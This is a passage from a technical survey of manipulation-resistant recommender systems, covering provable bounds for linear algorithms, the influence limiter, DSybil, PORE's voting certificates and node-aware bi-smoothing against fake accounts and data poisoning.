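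The asymptotic guarantee is much weaker than the linear one. The linear theorem holds for every finite dataset, even when attackers coordinate their accounts after seeing the honest ratings. The asymptotic theorem assumes that each fake account is drawn independently from one fixed distribution, and it does not give the number of accounts needed for the guarantee to hold.

As an example, Yan and Van Roy test a naive Bayes model, which assumes that users fall into hidden groups and that, within a group, ratings of different items are independent. The model is asymptotically linear if every rating is equally likely to be missing, whatever its value. This condition probably fails on real data, because users tend to watch films they expect to enjoy. Yan and Van Roy say that they apply the model anyway, in the hope that it will be robust.

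### Why nearest neighbours do not recover

The nearest-neighbour method of the first section is not linear, and Yan and Van Roy construct a case in which its distortion never shrinks. All honest users like the odd-numbered products and dislike the even-numbered ones. The products are grouped in pairs (1 and 2, 3 and 4, and so on), and for every possible choice of pairs, one honest account has rated those pairs and left the others blank. Each honest account has one fake counterpart, which copies its ratings and fills in the blank pairs with the opposite opinions.

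Suppose a user has rated the first ten products. To predict the rating of product 11, the algorithm looks for accounts that have rated it and agree with the user on all ten. These accounts form three groups of equal size: honest accounts, fake copies of those accounts, and fake accounts whose honest originals left product 11 blank. The first two groups like product 11 and the third does not, so the prediction is 2/3 instead of 1. The same error occurs at every odd-numbered product, while the even-numbered predictions are correct. The RMS distortion after any even number of ratings is therefore 1/(3√2), or about 0.24. With half the accounts fake, the bound for linear algorithms is below this value from the seventh rating on.

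Mistakes do not help the algorithm choose better neighbours, because when a fake account drops out, honest accounts do too, and the proportion of fake accounts stays the same. Yan and Van Roy concede that someone could design a nearest-neighbour method that handles this example, but it would be hard to know whether it handled every other one.

Yan and Van Roy also compared the methods on real ratings. They sampled 5,000 users with 200,000 ratings of 500 films from data released by Netflix, trained on 4,000 of the users and tested on the other 1,000. They added 444, 1,714 or 4,000 fake accounts, which made up 10%, 30% or 50% of the training accounts. Each fake account gave the top rating to the same 250 films and drew its other ratings from each film's usual distribution. They then removed ratings from the fake accounts at random until these accounts were as sparse as the honest ones.

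For users with up to 40 ratings, the distortion of kernel density estimation and naive Bayes stayed below the theoretical bound, which at 40 ratings is 0.036, 0.067 and 0.093 for the three shares of fake accounts. The distortion of a method using ten nearest neighbours was far above the bound. The two more robust methods were also more accurate than nearest neighbours on clean data for users with many ratings, and naive Bayes was the most accurate. All three were less accurate than Netflix's own system.

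The experiment used only one kind of attack, so it provides little evidence about the worst case. Kernel density estimation also had low distortion partly because its predictions are cautious, since it treats a blank as equally likely to be any rating. If half the honest accounts gave a film a 1 and the other half left it blank, it would predict about 0.75, while nearest neighbours would predict 1. Adding an equal number of fake accounts, with zeros in place of the ones, would lower both predictions to 0.5. The kernel density prediction would move only half as far because it started closer to 0.5.

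### The influence limiter

The algorithm in *The influence limiter* (Resnick and Sami, 2007) instead uses the order in which ratings arrive. It works on top of an existing recommender and keeps a reputation for each rater with respect to one target user, or a group of users who receive the same recommendations.

Suppose the target is Ana, and Ben's new account rates a film she has not seen. The recommender's predicted probability that she will like it was 0.5 before his rating and would be 0.9 if his rating counted in full. The influence limiter moves the prediction from 0.5 toward 0.9 by a fraction equal to Ben's reputation, capped at 1. With a starting reputation of 0.01, the prediction becomes 0.504.

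Later Ana watches the film and likes it. If Ben's rating had counted in full, it would have reduced the squared error from 0.25 to 0.01. He gets credit for his fraction of this improvement, 0.01 × 0.24, and his reputation grows to 0.0124. If Ana had disliked the film, his rating counted in full would have raised the error from 0.25 to 0.81, and his reputation would have fallen by 0.01 × 0.56.

These reputation updates limit the damage an account can do. A squared error between 0 and 1 cannot rise by more than 1, so an account never loses more reputation than it has. The squared error is also a convex function of the prediction, so moving a tenth of the way towards a bad prediction does at most a tenth of the harm of moving all the way. An account's actual harm is therefore at most the reputation it loses, and its actual benefit is at least the reputation it gains. An account that starts with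 a reputation of c/n can do at most c/n more harm than good over its lifetime, and n such accounts together can do at most c more harm than good.

Resnick and Sami, in *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits*, call a system (n, c)-robust if an attacker with at most n fake accounts cannot cause more than c units of total immediate damage across all items, where one unit is the damage from turning a perfect prediction into a completely wrong one. Their influence limiter achieves this for any chosen n and c, under mild technical assumptions about the attack but none about how many raters are honest. It also gives raters no reason to lie, because they gain influence by making the predictions more accurate.

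The proof limits only net damage, so an attacker can rate honestly for months and then use up all the reputation this earns by attacking one film. Resnick and Sami accept this deliberately, since a fixed limit for each item would also restrict the influence of raters with a long record of useful ratings.

A more serious gap is that the system counts only the immediate effect of a rating. In collaborative filtering, a rating also changes how the recommender uses later ratings, and an attacker who knows the algorithm can plan for this. Resnick and Sami regard this as a greater danger for recommenders than for prediction markets, from which they took the idea of paying people for moving a forecast in the right direction.

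Fake accounts can also exploit the credit given for voting early. Yu, Shi and colleagues (2009) point out in *DSybil* that if a news story is sure to become popular, fake accounts can rush to vote for it first and collect credit for information that honest users would have supplied anyway. By the influence limiter's accounting, the accounts' net damage is still at most c, but Ana may be worse off by more than c compared with a site that has no fake accounts.

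### What the limit costs honest raters

The influence limiter also discards useful information from honest raters. Ben had to start with almost no influence because nothing yet distinguished him from an attacker. With c = 1 and n = 100, if each of his ratings is as helpful as the first, his reputation grows by 24% each time and he reaches full influence after 22 films. With n = 10,000, he would start at 0.0001 and need 43 films.

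Real raters are less reliable than this. The appendix to Resnick and Sami's 2007 paper covers raters who supply correct probabilities for outcomes that are still uncertain. For squared error, the logarithm of such a rater's reputation grows in expectation by at least half the expected reduction in error. Reputation has to grow by a factor of n/c before the rater has full influence, so the total improvement lost before then is at most proportional to log(n/c).

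Resnick and Sami (2008) then proved, in *The information cost of manipulation-resistance in recommender systems*, that no (n, c)-robust system can avoid this loss. In the worst case, any such system must discard an amount of information proportional to log(n/c) from each genuine rater.

The proof uses fake accounts that guess at random. If 1,024 accounts guess whether Ana will like each film, with even odds of being right, on average one of them will be right about all of the first ten films. Its record is indistinguishable from a genuine expert's, so a robust system has to limit the influence of both. With a million accounts, a perfect record on 20 films doesn't prove expertise either. Resnick and Sami conclude that no useful recommender can resist an unlimited number of fake accounts, because it would have to discard everything that genuine raters contribute.

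### DSybil

*DSybil*'s guarantee assumes a limit, M, on how many fake accounts vote on any one item, so it does not seem to contradict this, even though Yu and colleagues say that the system withstands an unlimited number of fake accounts over time. The guarantee also relies on assumptions about honest users, which the influence limiter's damage bound does not need.

DSybil is for sites such as Digg, where users voted for news stories, and for file-sharing networks in which some files are corrupt. Every item is either good or bad for Ana, and at least a fraction p of the items on offer is good. Some honest users, called guides, share her taste and seldom vote for anything she would consider bad. The most important assumption is that a few of these guides have voted for a large share of the good items. The dimension, D, is the smallest number of guides whose votes together cover a fraction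 f of the good items. DSybil does not need to know any of these values.

For each user, DSybil keeps a separate record of how much to trust every other account. All accounts start at zero. In each round it does the following, with the settings that Yu and colleagues use for their main bound:

1. Add up the trust of the accounts that voted for each item. If any item has a total of at least 1, recommend one of those items. They call such an item "overwhelming". If there is none, recommend an item at random.
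2. If Ana finds the item bad, halve the trust of everyone who voted for it.
3. If the item is good and was a random pick, share 0.5 units of trust equally among those of its voters who had none, then double the trust of all its voters.
4. If the item is good and was overwhelming, change nothing.

The last rule prevents fake accounts from gaining trust by voting for items that Ana would have received anyway. Without it, all M fake accounts could vote for every good item until each had a trust of 1. Each could then get one bad item recommended on its own, so Ana would receive about M bad recommendations. The rule also lets fake accounts stop the guides from gaining trust, by voting for a good item to make it overwhelming, but the proof shows that they cannot do this for long enough to have much effect.

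Let W be the largest number of honest votes on any item. A guide's first share of trust is at least 0.5/(W + M), and no account's trust can exceed 2, so a guide's trust can double at most about log₂(4(W + M)) times, which is 36 when M is ten billion. It doubles each time a random pick gives Ana a good item that the guide voted for. There can be at most about D · log₂(4(W + M)) such picks in total. Each random pick has at least a p · f chance of being one of them, which limits the expected number of random picks, including the bad ones.

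Bad items can also reach Ana because they are overwhelming. Each of these costs its voters at least half a unit of trust, and accounts gain trust only from good random picks, whose number is already limited. Adding the two kinds of bad recommendation gives

expected number of bad recommendations ≤ ((1 + 2p)/(p · f)) · D · ⌈log₂(4(W + M))⌉.

Yu and colleagues count at most 1.5 units of new trust for each good random pick, but the third rule also doubles the trust it has just added, so the correct maximum is 2 and the factor 1 + 2p should be 1 + 3p. The bound still grows the same way with D and M. With p = 0.5, f = 0.6, D = 5 and M = 10 billion, the corrected bound is 1,500 bad recommendations over Ana's entire use of the system, and a tenfold increase in M adds roughly 140.

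### The matching lower bound

Yu and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can do fundamentally better. Suppose there are 1,023 fake accounts and one guide, and each round offers one good item and one bad one. Half of the 1,024 accounts, including the guide, vote for the good item, and the other half vote for the bad one. No algorithm can tell the two items apart, so any algorithm picks the bad one with probability one half. After Ana's feedback, 512 accounts are still possible guides, and they split the same way in the next round. This can continue for ten rounds, with five bad recommendations on average. Repeating the sequence with D different guides gives a lower bound of about (D/2) · log₂ M bad recommendations for p = 0.5.

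Yu and colleagues call DSybil optimal in the sense that both bounds grow with D and with the logarithm of M. The constants differ greatly, so for the values above, the lower bound is 82 bad recommendations and the upper bound is 1,500.

### How DSybil's assumptions fare on Digg

Whether D is small depends on how people vote. Yu and colleagues collected a year of Digg votes, from August 2007 to July 2008, with about 497,000 users, 36,000 stories and 45 million votes. They drew 1% of the users at random and treated them as Ana's guides. Fewer than five of these guides covered 60% of the stories. If every user had voted equally often, it would have taken about 240. So few were needed because a few people vote on very many stories. The count stayed around five even after Yu and colleagues removed the 100 most active voters. They found similarly uneven voting in data from other sites.

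The weak point of this test is that it chose guides at random. Digg's data did not show which users shared anyone's taste. Someone who votes for thousands of stories probably has broad interests, and may often vote for stories that a reader with narrower interests would find bad. Occasional disagreements add only a little to the loss, but frequent ones would mean that the person is not a guide.

Yu and colleagues calculated the loss by supposing that Ana reads 20 stories a day, from 100 good ones and 100 bad ones that they added themselves. If up to ten billion fake accounts vote on each story, at most about 12% of the stories she reads are bad (about 15% with the corrected constant). In their experiment, 1.3% were bad without an attack. Good stories averaged only 1,239 honest votes each, about 12 of them from guides, so a simple vote count would have been useless against such an attack.

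The bound improves if the attack starts later, because guides who gain trust before the attack do not have to share it with billions of fake accounts. The published figure falls from 12% to 6% if the attack starts after one day of normal use, and to 4% if it starts after a month.

Yu and colleagues propose using computational puzzles to impose the limit M. Once the votes on some item exceed a threshold such as a billion, every account must compute for a minute each week to keep its right to vote. They estimate that casting ten billion votes on one story would then require a network of about a million hijacked computers. The puzzles can be crude because even a large error in M changes the loss only slightly.

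### What each system has to observe

The three guarantees need different information.

| System | What it must observe | What it assumes about honest users | Limit on the attacker | What the proof bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear algorithms | Everyone's ratings, including the user's own | The user's ratings follow the clean model | A share r of all accounts | Average distortion over the n items rated |
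| Influence limiter | The order in which ratings arrive, and the user's later rating of the same items | Nothing, for the bound on damage | n accounts | Immediate damage minus benefit |
| DSybil | Which account cast each vote, and whether the user liked each recommended item | A few like-minded users cover many good items | M fake votes on any item | Expected number of bad recommendations |

Linear algorithms need the least data and could run on the ordinary rating matrix that a site already has. The influence limiter needs a record of the prediction before and after every rating. It also learns only from items that the user eventually rates, and Resnick and Sami leave the correction for this selection bias to future work. DSybil can ignore the order of the votes, but it cannot use star ratings and needs a verdict from Ana on every item she receives. On a news site, the time she spends reading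 may serve as that verdict.

The bounds include some quantities that no site can observe directly. A site running a linear algorithm does not know r, and it needs at least an upper limit on r to calculate how much distortion to expect. The operator of the influence limiter sets its parameters in advance, so they have to guess how many fake accounts an attacker will create, and guessing too high makes the limiter slower to give weight to genuine raters. DSybil does not need this guess, but its bound on the number of bad recommendations still depends on M and on a dimension that the site can only estimate from past votes.

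More surprisingly, the loss from resisting fake accounts is logarithmic in all three cases: ln(1 + F/H) for linear algorithms, log(n/c) for the influence limiter and log M for DSybil. In the worked examples, each informative rating removes a fixed proportion of the remaining weight or suspects, so a hundred times as many fake accounts take only a few more ratings to rule out. This also explains why Yu and colleagues find that how long honest users stay active matters more than how many of them there are. Doubling the number of items each honest user votes on roughly halves the dimension and therefore the loss, whereas doubling the number of honest users who vote in the same way only subtracts a constant from the logarithm.

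It also explains why none of these systems can do much for a new user. Until Ana has given some feedback, they cannot tell the fake accounts from the honest ones. A linear algorithm gives both the same weight, the influence limiter gives both very little influence, and DSybil assigns no trust to either and recommends items at random.

Later work weakened some of the assumptions. Truong, Kiyavash and Borkar proposed an algorithm that does not require a large share of the items to be good or any expert to have exactly the user's taste. They proved a bound on its loss and reported that it outperformed DSybil in simulations. Christiano's *Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* (2016) addresses a related problem in which members of a community decide whether to interact with one another. Its guarantee holds simultaneously for every group of honest users, including groups with incompatible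 tastes, and the worst-case loss per user does not depend on the size of the community.

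## Certificates from voting among models trained on random subsets of users

PORE (Jia et al., 2023) gives a guarantee about the contents of a particular top-N list, which the early bounds do not. For each user, it computes the certified intersection size r for a given number e of fake users. It works with any recommendation algorithm because the proof depends only on how many models the fake users can affect.

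### Votes from random samples of users

PORE draws s of the n users at random and trains an ordinary recommender on only those users' complete rows of ratings. This base recommender suggests N′ items to each user in the sample and none to anyone else. PORE repeats this many times, and each base recommender gives one vote to every item it suggests to a user, regardless of the item's rank. The ensemble then shows each user the N items with the most votes for that user. In most of the experiments, N′ is 1 and N is 10.

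Each possible sample of users yields one base recommender, and the item probability p_i is the share of these recommenders that suggest item i to a given user.

Slides for a talk by Jia and colleagues contain an example with four genuine users and one fake account. When a single recommender trains on all five accounts, the fake account changes the third user's recommendation from item 1 to item 2. In the ensemble, each recommender instead trains on one of four samples of two accounts, and the third user is in three of these samples. Two of those three exclude the fake account and produce votes for item 1, and the other includes it and produces a vote for item 2, so the third user still gets item 1.

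### Counting the samples that contain a fake user

Suppose Maya is one of n genuine users and an attacker adds e fake ones, for a total of n′ = n + e. A share τ = C(n, s)/C(n′, s) of the possible samples then contains no fake user, where C(n, s) is the number of ways to choose s users from n. These are exactly the samples that were possible before the attack, so they produce the same votes. An item in Maya's reference set therefore keeps a probability of at least τp_i. The probability falls to τp_i only if no sample with a fake user produces a vote for the item.

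A rival item j outside the reference set keeps τp_j from the clean samples. At worst, it also gains a vote from every sample that contains both Maya and a fake user. Samples without Maya give her no votes at all, so the attacker gains nothing from them. After the attack C(n′ − 1, s − 1) samples contain Maya, and C(n − 1, s − 1) of these are clean. The attacker controls the rest. Dividing their number by C(n, s), the number of clean samples, gives

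σ = [C(n′ − 1, s − 1) − C(n − 1, s − 1)] / C(n, s) = (s/n′) · C(n′, s)/C(n, s) − s/n.

The second form, which Jia and colleagues use, follows because Maya appears in a fraction s/n of all samples before the attack and s/n′ after it. The rival's probability is now at most τ(p_j + σ), so item i stays ahead of item j whenever p_i > p_j + σ. Because the denominator counts only clean samples, σ can exceed 1.

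On MovieLens-100k, with 943 users and samples of 200, C(944, 200)/C(943, 200) is 944/744 for one fake user, and σ is 200/744 − 200/943, or 0.057. For five fake users, σ is 0.48. With one vote per base recommender, no item's probability can exceed Maya's share of the clean samples, 0.212, so no item can lead a rival by 0.48. Comparing items in pairs therefore certifies nothing against five fake users, and it already fails at three, where σ is 0.219.

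### Ten places are harder to take than one

To remove every reference item from Maya's list, the attacker has to fill all ten places with rivals. Each sample that contains a fake user casts only one vote, so the rivals have to share the 0.48. If P is their total probability before the attack, the weakest of the ten ends up with at most τ(P + 0.48)/10, because the smallest of ten numbers cannot exceed their average. A reference item with a probability above (P + 0.48)/10 is therefore certain to stay in the list.

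P is between 0 and 0.212, so the threshold is between 0.048 and 0.069. The upper end is slightly higher than necessary because the reference item and its rivals share the same 0.212. Accounting for this lowers the upper end to 0.063, so any item with 30% of Maya's votes is safe from five fake users.

The theorem applies the same argument to every r. Rank the reference items by probability, and let p_(r) be the probability of the rth. From the items outside the reference set, take the N − r + 1 with the highest probabilities. Let P_c be the total for the c weakest of these, and let p_v be the probability of the weakest one. At least r reference items remain in the list if

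p_(r) > min( min over c of (P_c + N′σ)/c , p_v + σ ),

apart from a negligible rounding term. To see why, suppose fewer than r reference items remained. At least one of the top r reference items would then be missing, and at least N − r + 1 rivals would be in the list, each with at least as many votes as the missing item. The inequality rules this out. The certified r is the largest value that satisfies it, or zero if none does.

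With N′ = 1, the certified r must therefore be below (N + 1) · τ · n′/n, which for a list of ten is about eleven times the share of clean samples. The table gives this limit for MovieLens-100k, along with the probability an item must have to be certified on its own.

| Fake users | Clean samples | σ | Threshold for one certified item | Largest possible r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79% | 0.057 | 0.006–0.024 | 8 |
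| 2 | 62% | 0.129 | 0.013–0.031 | 6 |
| 5 | 30% | 0.480 | 0.048–0.063 | 3 |
| 10 | 9% | 2.029 | 0.203–0.204 | 1 |

Only an ideal user, whose votes were all split equally among reference items, would reach the largest possible r. With eleven fake users, the theorem cannot certify anything for any user at these settings.

### From counted votes to a certified r

There are more than 10²⁰⁰ ways to choose 200 users from 943, so nobody can compute an item probability exactly. Jia and colleagues train T = 100,000 base recommenders on random samples and count how many suggest each item. The Clopper–Pearson method then turns each count into a confidence limit. If 8,000 of the 100,000 suggest an item, its lower limit is the lowest probability at which a count of 8,000 or more is still plausible.

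The more limits that have to hold at once, the smaller the probability of error each one can be allowed. Jia and colleagues accept a total error of 0.001 and, by the Bonferroni correction, divide it equally among all user-item pairs. On MovieLens-100k, each limit may then be wrong with a probability of 0.001/(943 × 1,682), about 6 in ten billion. At this level, 8,000 votes out of 100,000 still give a lower limit of about 0.075, enough to certify the item against five fake users. With 80 votes out of 1,000, the same share, the limit would be about 0.038, which is too low. Certificates therefore need a much larger ensemble than good recommendations do.

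Jia and colleagues' formula for the upper limits uses the parameters of the lower limit, so it gives an upper limit of zero for an item without votes. The standard formula gives 0.0002 for such an item when T is 100,000, so the error hardly matters there, but it matters more for small ensembles.

The algorithm substitutes the limits for the true probabilities and finds r by binary search. As r grows, the left side of the inequality falls and the right side rises, so it can test a middle value and discard half of the remaining candidates each time. The chance that any user's r is wrong is at most 0.001.

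### Why the classifier theorem certifies nothing here

Jia and colleagues built a baseline from the bagging theorem for classifiers. They computed how many fake users each reference item could withstand before the strongest rival might overtake it, then counted the items that could withstand at least e fake users. On MovieLens-10M, the baseline's certified accuracy falls to zero with a single fake user. They attribute its poor results to the way it treats each item separately.

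The classifier theorem also cannot certify any item in a recommender against even one fake user. For insertions, Jia and colleagues showed in 2020 that a label keeps its place if its lead exceeds (n′/n)^s − 1. With n = 943 users, samples of s = 200 and one fake user (n′ = 944), this threshold is 0.236, but no item can have a lead above 0.212. The threshold is too high because the theorem counts every sample with a fake user as a possible vote for the rival, although 79% of these samples leave Maya out and so cannot produce a vote on her recommendations. Changing the sample size does not help, because (1 + 1/n)^s − 1 is at least s/n by Bernoulli's inequality, and no item's lead can exceed s/n. Classifiers don't have this problem because every model in the ensemble labels a given photograph.

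Counting only the samples that contain Maya lowers the required lead from 0.236 to 0.057, which makes certificates possible against one fake user. The joint bound over several rivals then extends the certificates to five or more fake users.

The joint bound comes from work on images. In *Certified Robustness for Top-k Predictions against Adversarial Perturbations via Randomized Smoothing*, Jia, Cao and colleagues (2019) certified that a given label stays among a classifier's top k. Their classifier had a certified top-5 accuracy of 62.8% on ImageNet for perturbations with an ℓ2 norm below 0.5. In *MultiGuard*, Jia, Qu and Gong (2022) certified how many of the correct labels remain in the predicted set for photographs of several objects. On VOC 2007, with three predicted labels and a radius of 0.5, their method had a certified precision of 31.3%, compared with 24.3% for the top-k method. Both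 *MultiGuard* and PORE rely on a version of the Neyman–Pearson lemma that handles several outputs together.

In *MultiGuard* the joint argument also improves the guarantee for the correct labels, whereas in PORE it only helps to limit the competing items. With Gaussian noise, an attack reduces the probability of some noisy images much more than others, and the correct labels cannot all depend on the worst-affected images. In PORE every clean sample loses the same share of its weight, so all the reference items can have their worst-case loss at once.

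### Results on film ratings

Jia and colleagues tested PORE with two base algorithms. Item-based recommendation (IR) suggests films similar to those the user has rated, and Bayesian Personalized Ranking (BPR) learns to rank films the user has rated above films they have not rated. For the case with no attack, the table compares the precision of a single recommender trained on all users with that of an ensemble.

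| Precision@10 | Single IR | Ensemble IR | Single BPR | Ensemble BPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens-100k | 0.331 | 0.333 | 0.350 | 0.352 |
| MovieLens-1M | 0.270 | 0.263 | 0.324 | 0.363 |

Voting barely reduced clean precision here, although each base recommender was trained on only 300 of the 943 users in MovieLens-100k, or 1,000 of the 6,040 in MovieLens-1M. Recall also changed little. The largest drop was for BPR on MovieLens-100k, from 0.182 to 0.173. Film ratings may be a favourable case, since the average user in MovieLens-100k has rated 6% of the catalogue. In a shop with a million products, two random samples of customers might have few purchases in common.

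These clean results come from larger samples than the main certified results, which use samples of 200 and 500 users. Jia and colleagues report that clean accuracy was similar for all the sample sizes they tried, while certified accuracy varied. Larger samples gave better certificates against very few fake users, but the certificates deteriorated faster as e grew, because a larger sample is more likely to include a fake user.

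The number N′ of items per base recommender has a similar trade-off. With N′ = 1, certified accuracy at e = 1 was lower than with larger values, but it stayed above zero up to a larger number of fake users. A larger N′ gives genuine favourites more votes, but the attacker also gets N′ votes from every sample that contains a fake user. Longer final lists had lower clean precision, and their certified precision fell more slowly as fake users were added, as expected when the attacker has more places to fill. IR and BPR had similar certified accuracy, except that BPR's certified precision was higher on MovieLens-1M.

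Training the base recommenders takes a lot of computation. Drawing 100,000 samples of 200 users means processing 20 million user rows, about 21,000 times the number in MovieLens-100k. For MovieLens-1M, the default settings require processing about 8,300 times the number of rows in the dataset. Training time grew linearly with both the number of samples and their size. Jia and colleagues point out that the base recommenders can train in parallel and that IR takes less computation than BPR. But a platform whose data change every day would have to repeat the training to keep its certificates up to date.

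For MovieLens-10M they cut the ensemble to 1,000 base recommenders with 5,000 users each, because each one took longer to train. They report that PORE still produces certificates, but the confidence limits make these very hard to obtain. The dataset has roughly 70,000 users, so each user is in about 7% of the samples and receives about 70 votes. After the Bonferroni correction, a film that gets no votes from 1,000 models has a standard upper limit of 0.027. With ten such rivals, a film needs about 71 votes for its lower limit to be high enough to certify it against one fake user, so practically all of a typical user's votes would have to go to the same film. If the experiment used the printed formula for the upper limits, its certificates overstate the model's robustness.

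Jia and colleagues bound the rivals' total probability by subtracting the reference items' probabilities from N′. Because Maya is in exactly s/n of the possible samples, one can subtract them from N′ · s/n instead. About 33 votes would then be enough.

### Clean data and a finite ensemble

The algorithm needs a clean rating matrix to compute r, but a platform that already has fake accounts does not have one. Jia and colleagues suggest that sampling the clean data distribution may provide such a matrix.

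The same counting also gives a bound from the contaminated data, although Jia and colleagues do not derive it. If up to five of the 943 observed accounts are fake, at most 14.8% of the samples contain both Maya and a fake account. If item i leads item j by more than 0.148 in the observed item probabilities, it would also lead on the clean data, because removing the samples with fake accounts takes at most 0.148 from item i and cannot add votes to item j. Such a lead is possible, unlike the 0.48 for five added accounts. With N′ = 1, an item would need about 70% of Maya's votes to have it, so the bound would be more useful with a larger N′.

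The theorem describes an ensemble of all possible base recommenders, but a real platform trains a finite number and ranks items by estimated probabilities, so two items with nearly equal probabilities may appear in the wrong order. Cohen and colleagues handled this problem in image classification by letting the smoothed classifier abstain when the vote was too close. PORE always returns a list, and its error limit of 0.001 covers the calculation of r but not the sampling error in the list that Maya sees.

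### Fake profiles and the size of the budget

PORE allows a fake user to rate every item. In MovieLens-100k, one such user would add ratings equal to 1.7% of the genuine ones. Jia and colleagues suggest limiting the number of ratings per fake user to get stronger certificates.

They also concede that r may fall to zero when the share of fake users is large, and say that finding a useful guarantee for that case is an open problem. For a list of ten with N′ = 1, the theorem can certify an item only if more than about one sample in eleven is clean. The largest number of fake users it can handle is therefore roughly 2.4n/s. That is 10 fake users on MovieLens-100k, 27 on MovieLens-1M and about 30 on MovieLens-10M. As a share of the genuine users, the limit falls from 1.1% to less than 0.05%, because the samples grow from 200 users to 5,000. Smaller samples would allow a larger share, but each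 base recommender would have less data to learn from.

Real attacks may not need more than this. *IndirectAD* (2025) describes an attack that promotes a target item by linking it to a "trigger" item closer to users' current tastes. With 0.1% of the Amazon Books data poisoned, the target entered the top-20 recommendations of 1.14% of users, while the closest comparable attack with fake profiles reached no users. With 0.05% poisoned, it reached 0.38%. A certificate against 1% fake users would cover attacks of this size, but one against 0.05% would barely do so. However, these attacks promote a single item, and Jia and colleagues did not design PORE to stop that.

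### Attacks that promote one chosen item

Jia and colleagues leave targeted attacks to future work. They want an upper bound on the number of genuine users who see the target item. Their theorem already implies such a bound, although they do not derive it.

To keep the target X out of the list, let the reference set contain every other item and require r = N, as before. The number of rivals in the theorem is then N − r + 1 = 1, and the inequality becomes

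p_(N) > p_X + σ.

The Nth most probable of the other items must have a probability more than σ above the target's. The joint bound does not help here, because the attacker needs only one place in the recommendations and can give the target every vote from the samples that contain fake users.

This condition cannot be satisfied at the default settings. With one vote per base recommender, Maya's ten best items have a total probability of 0.212, so the tenth can have at most 0.021, which is below the σ of 0.057 for a single fake user. The condition could be satisfied with samples of 86 users or fewer, but only if her votes were spread almost evenly over ten items.

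A larger N′ works much better. If each base recommender suggests ten items, all ten of Maya's final items could appear in every list she receives. Against one fake user, the share of her lists containing the tenth item then has to exceed the share containing X by at least 27 percentage points. The required lead rises to 61 points against two fake users, and no lead is large enough against three. On MovieLens-1M, with samples of 500, the required lead is only 9 points for one fake user and 68 points for six (about 0.1% of the accounts), and the method can in principle handle up to eight.

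Users who meet the condition cannot be shown X, so the number of remaining users is the upper bound that Jia and colleagues asked for. If 60% of users meet it, an attack with e fake users can show X to at most 40%. The result also covers a new product that the attacker adds to the catalogue, for which p_X is zero. How useful the bound is depends on how often the base recommenders agree about a user's tenth-best item. Jia and colleagues did not report this, but anyone who reruns their experiment with N′ = 10 could calculate it from the vote counts.

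For classifiers, *Provably Reliable Conformal Prediction Sets in the Presence of Data Poisoning* (2024) gives a similar guarantee. The method combines several sets of plausible labels by majority vote. For each label outside the majority set, it counts the individual sets that provably exclude the label however the attacker poisons the training data. Only the remaining sets can vote for the label, so it stays out if there are too few of them. The paper calls this "size reliability" because it prevents attacks that make prediction sets larger and less informative. For a shop, keeping an item out of a recommendation list affects which items get exposure.

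### Improvements available from classifier research

PORE has had few direct successors. *Node-aware Bi-smoothing* (2023) cites it and certifies graph-learning models against injected nodes, which can represent fake users in a recommender. Research on voting classifiers has advanced further, and some of its results could address weaknesses in PORE.

One of these weaknesses is that the certified averages assume a separate worst attack for every user. In *On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2022) instead calculate how many predictions a single attack can change at once. They write this as an integer program, an optimisation problem whose variables are zeros and ones. A version for recommenders would have to record which places in which users' lists the attacker can take at once. That problem is larger, but solving it would show how much of the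 loss in a certified average a single attack could actually cause.

Chen and colleagues also replace random samples with subsets chosen by a hash function, a fixed rule that assigns training examples to models. This lets them control how many models each poisoned example can influence. Since the subsets are fixed, one could count a recommender's votes exactly, without the confidence limits that cause problems for small ensembles. The certificate would also apply to the ensemble actually in use.

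The hash rule must still place each genuine user in many subsets. With non-overlapping subsets like those of Levine and Feizi, Maya would receive a list from only one model, so a vote would be impossible. Algorithms that can serve users outside their training data don't need this overlap. For example, an item-based recommender could learn which films are similar from one group of users and apply those similarities to Maya's history.

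Jia and colleagues themselves propose using knowledge of the base algorithm. PORE assumes that a single fake row gives the attacker complete control of every base recommender that trains on it, which is far too pessimistic for an algorithm that averages over 200 users. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) removes the corresponding assumption for classifiers whose training labels an attacker can change. It first calculates how many changed labels each base classifier can withstand before its vote moves to a given class. It then finds the fewest label changes that would move enough votes to change the ensemble's decision, which is a version of the knapsack problem. The running time of this step grows with the number of classes and the square of the number of base classifiers.

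Doing the same for PORE would require a robustness certificate for each base recommender. One fake user can also be in many samples at once, so the number of fake users needed to change several votes would not simply be the sum of the numbers needed to change each one, as it is for disjoint subsets. With 100,000 base recommenders, even a quick certificate for each would add considerable computation. The hardest part, though, is proving anything useful about a single recommender trained on poisoned data.

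## Certificates when each fake user has a limited number of interactions

PORE lets each fake user rate the entire catalogue. *Node-aware Bi-smoothing* certifies recommendations against a weaker attacker, whose accounts can each rate only a few items. It treats the rating matrix as a graph of users and items, with ratings as edges. The attacker can inject at most ρ new users with at most τ ratings each. (In PORE's formulas, τ was the share of clean samples. Here it is a number of ratings.)

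*Trustworthy Graph Learning* (Lai, 2025), a doctoral thesis by the method's lead author, argues that a certificate with no limit on each fake node's edges assumes an unnecessarily strong attacker, because a fake node with a huge number of edges is easy to detect. Attackers can also do a lot with very few edges. Lai cites an attack that doubled a graph classifier's error rate by adding one node and one edge.

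### Deleting users and ratings at random

As in PORE, many base recommenders vote on each user's list, but each one trains on a randomly thinned copy of the graph. To make each copy, the method deletes each user and all their ratings with probability p_n, then deletes each remaining rating with probability p_e. Each base recommender votes for N′ items for every user who still has at least one rating.

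A fake user is harmless in a thinned graph if the random deletion has removed either the account or all of its ratings. (The base recommenders ignore empty accounts in training, so these cannot affect anyone else.) The probability that all ρ fake users are harmless is

p̂ = (p_n + (1 − p_n) · p_e^τ)^ρ.

Suppose p_n and p_e are both 0.8, and the attacker adds five fake users with ten ratings each. Each fake user is removed with probability 80%. If it survives, it loses all ten ratings with probability 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. Each fake user is therefore harmless in about 80% + (20% × 11%) = 82% of the graphs, and all five are harmless in 37%.

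Deleting whole users is much more effective than deleting only ratings, because the fake ratings all belong to a few accounts. Deleting only ratings would not work because all 50 fake ratings would have to disappear at once, which happens in about one graph in 70,000. An older certificate for graph classifiers deletes only edges, and in Lai's tests its certified accuracy was zero against three injected nodes with five edges each.

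### The bound on item probabilities

Suppose Maya has 90 ratings in the training data. She has no ratings left in a thinned graph with probability

p_0 = p_n + (1 − p_n) · p_e^d,

where d is her number of ratings. With d = 90 the second term is negligible, so she receives votes in 20% of the graphs.

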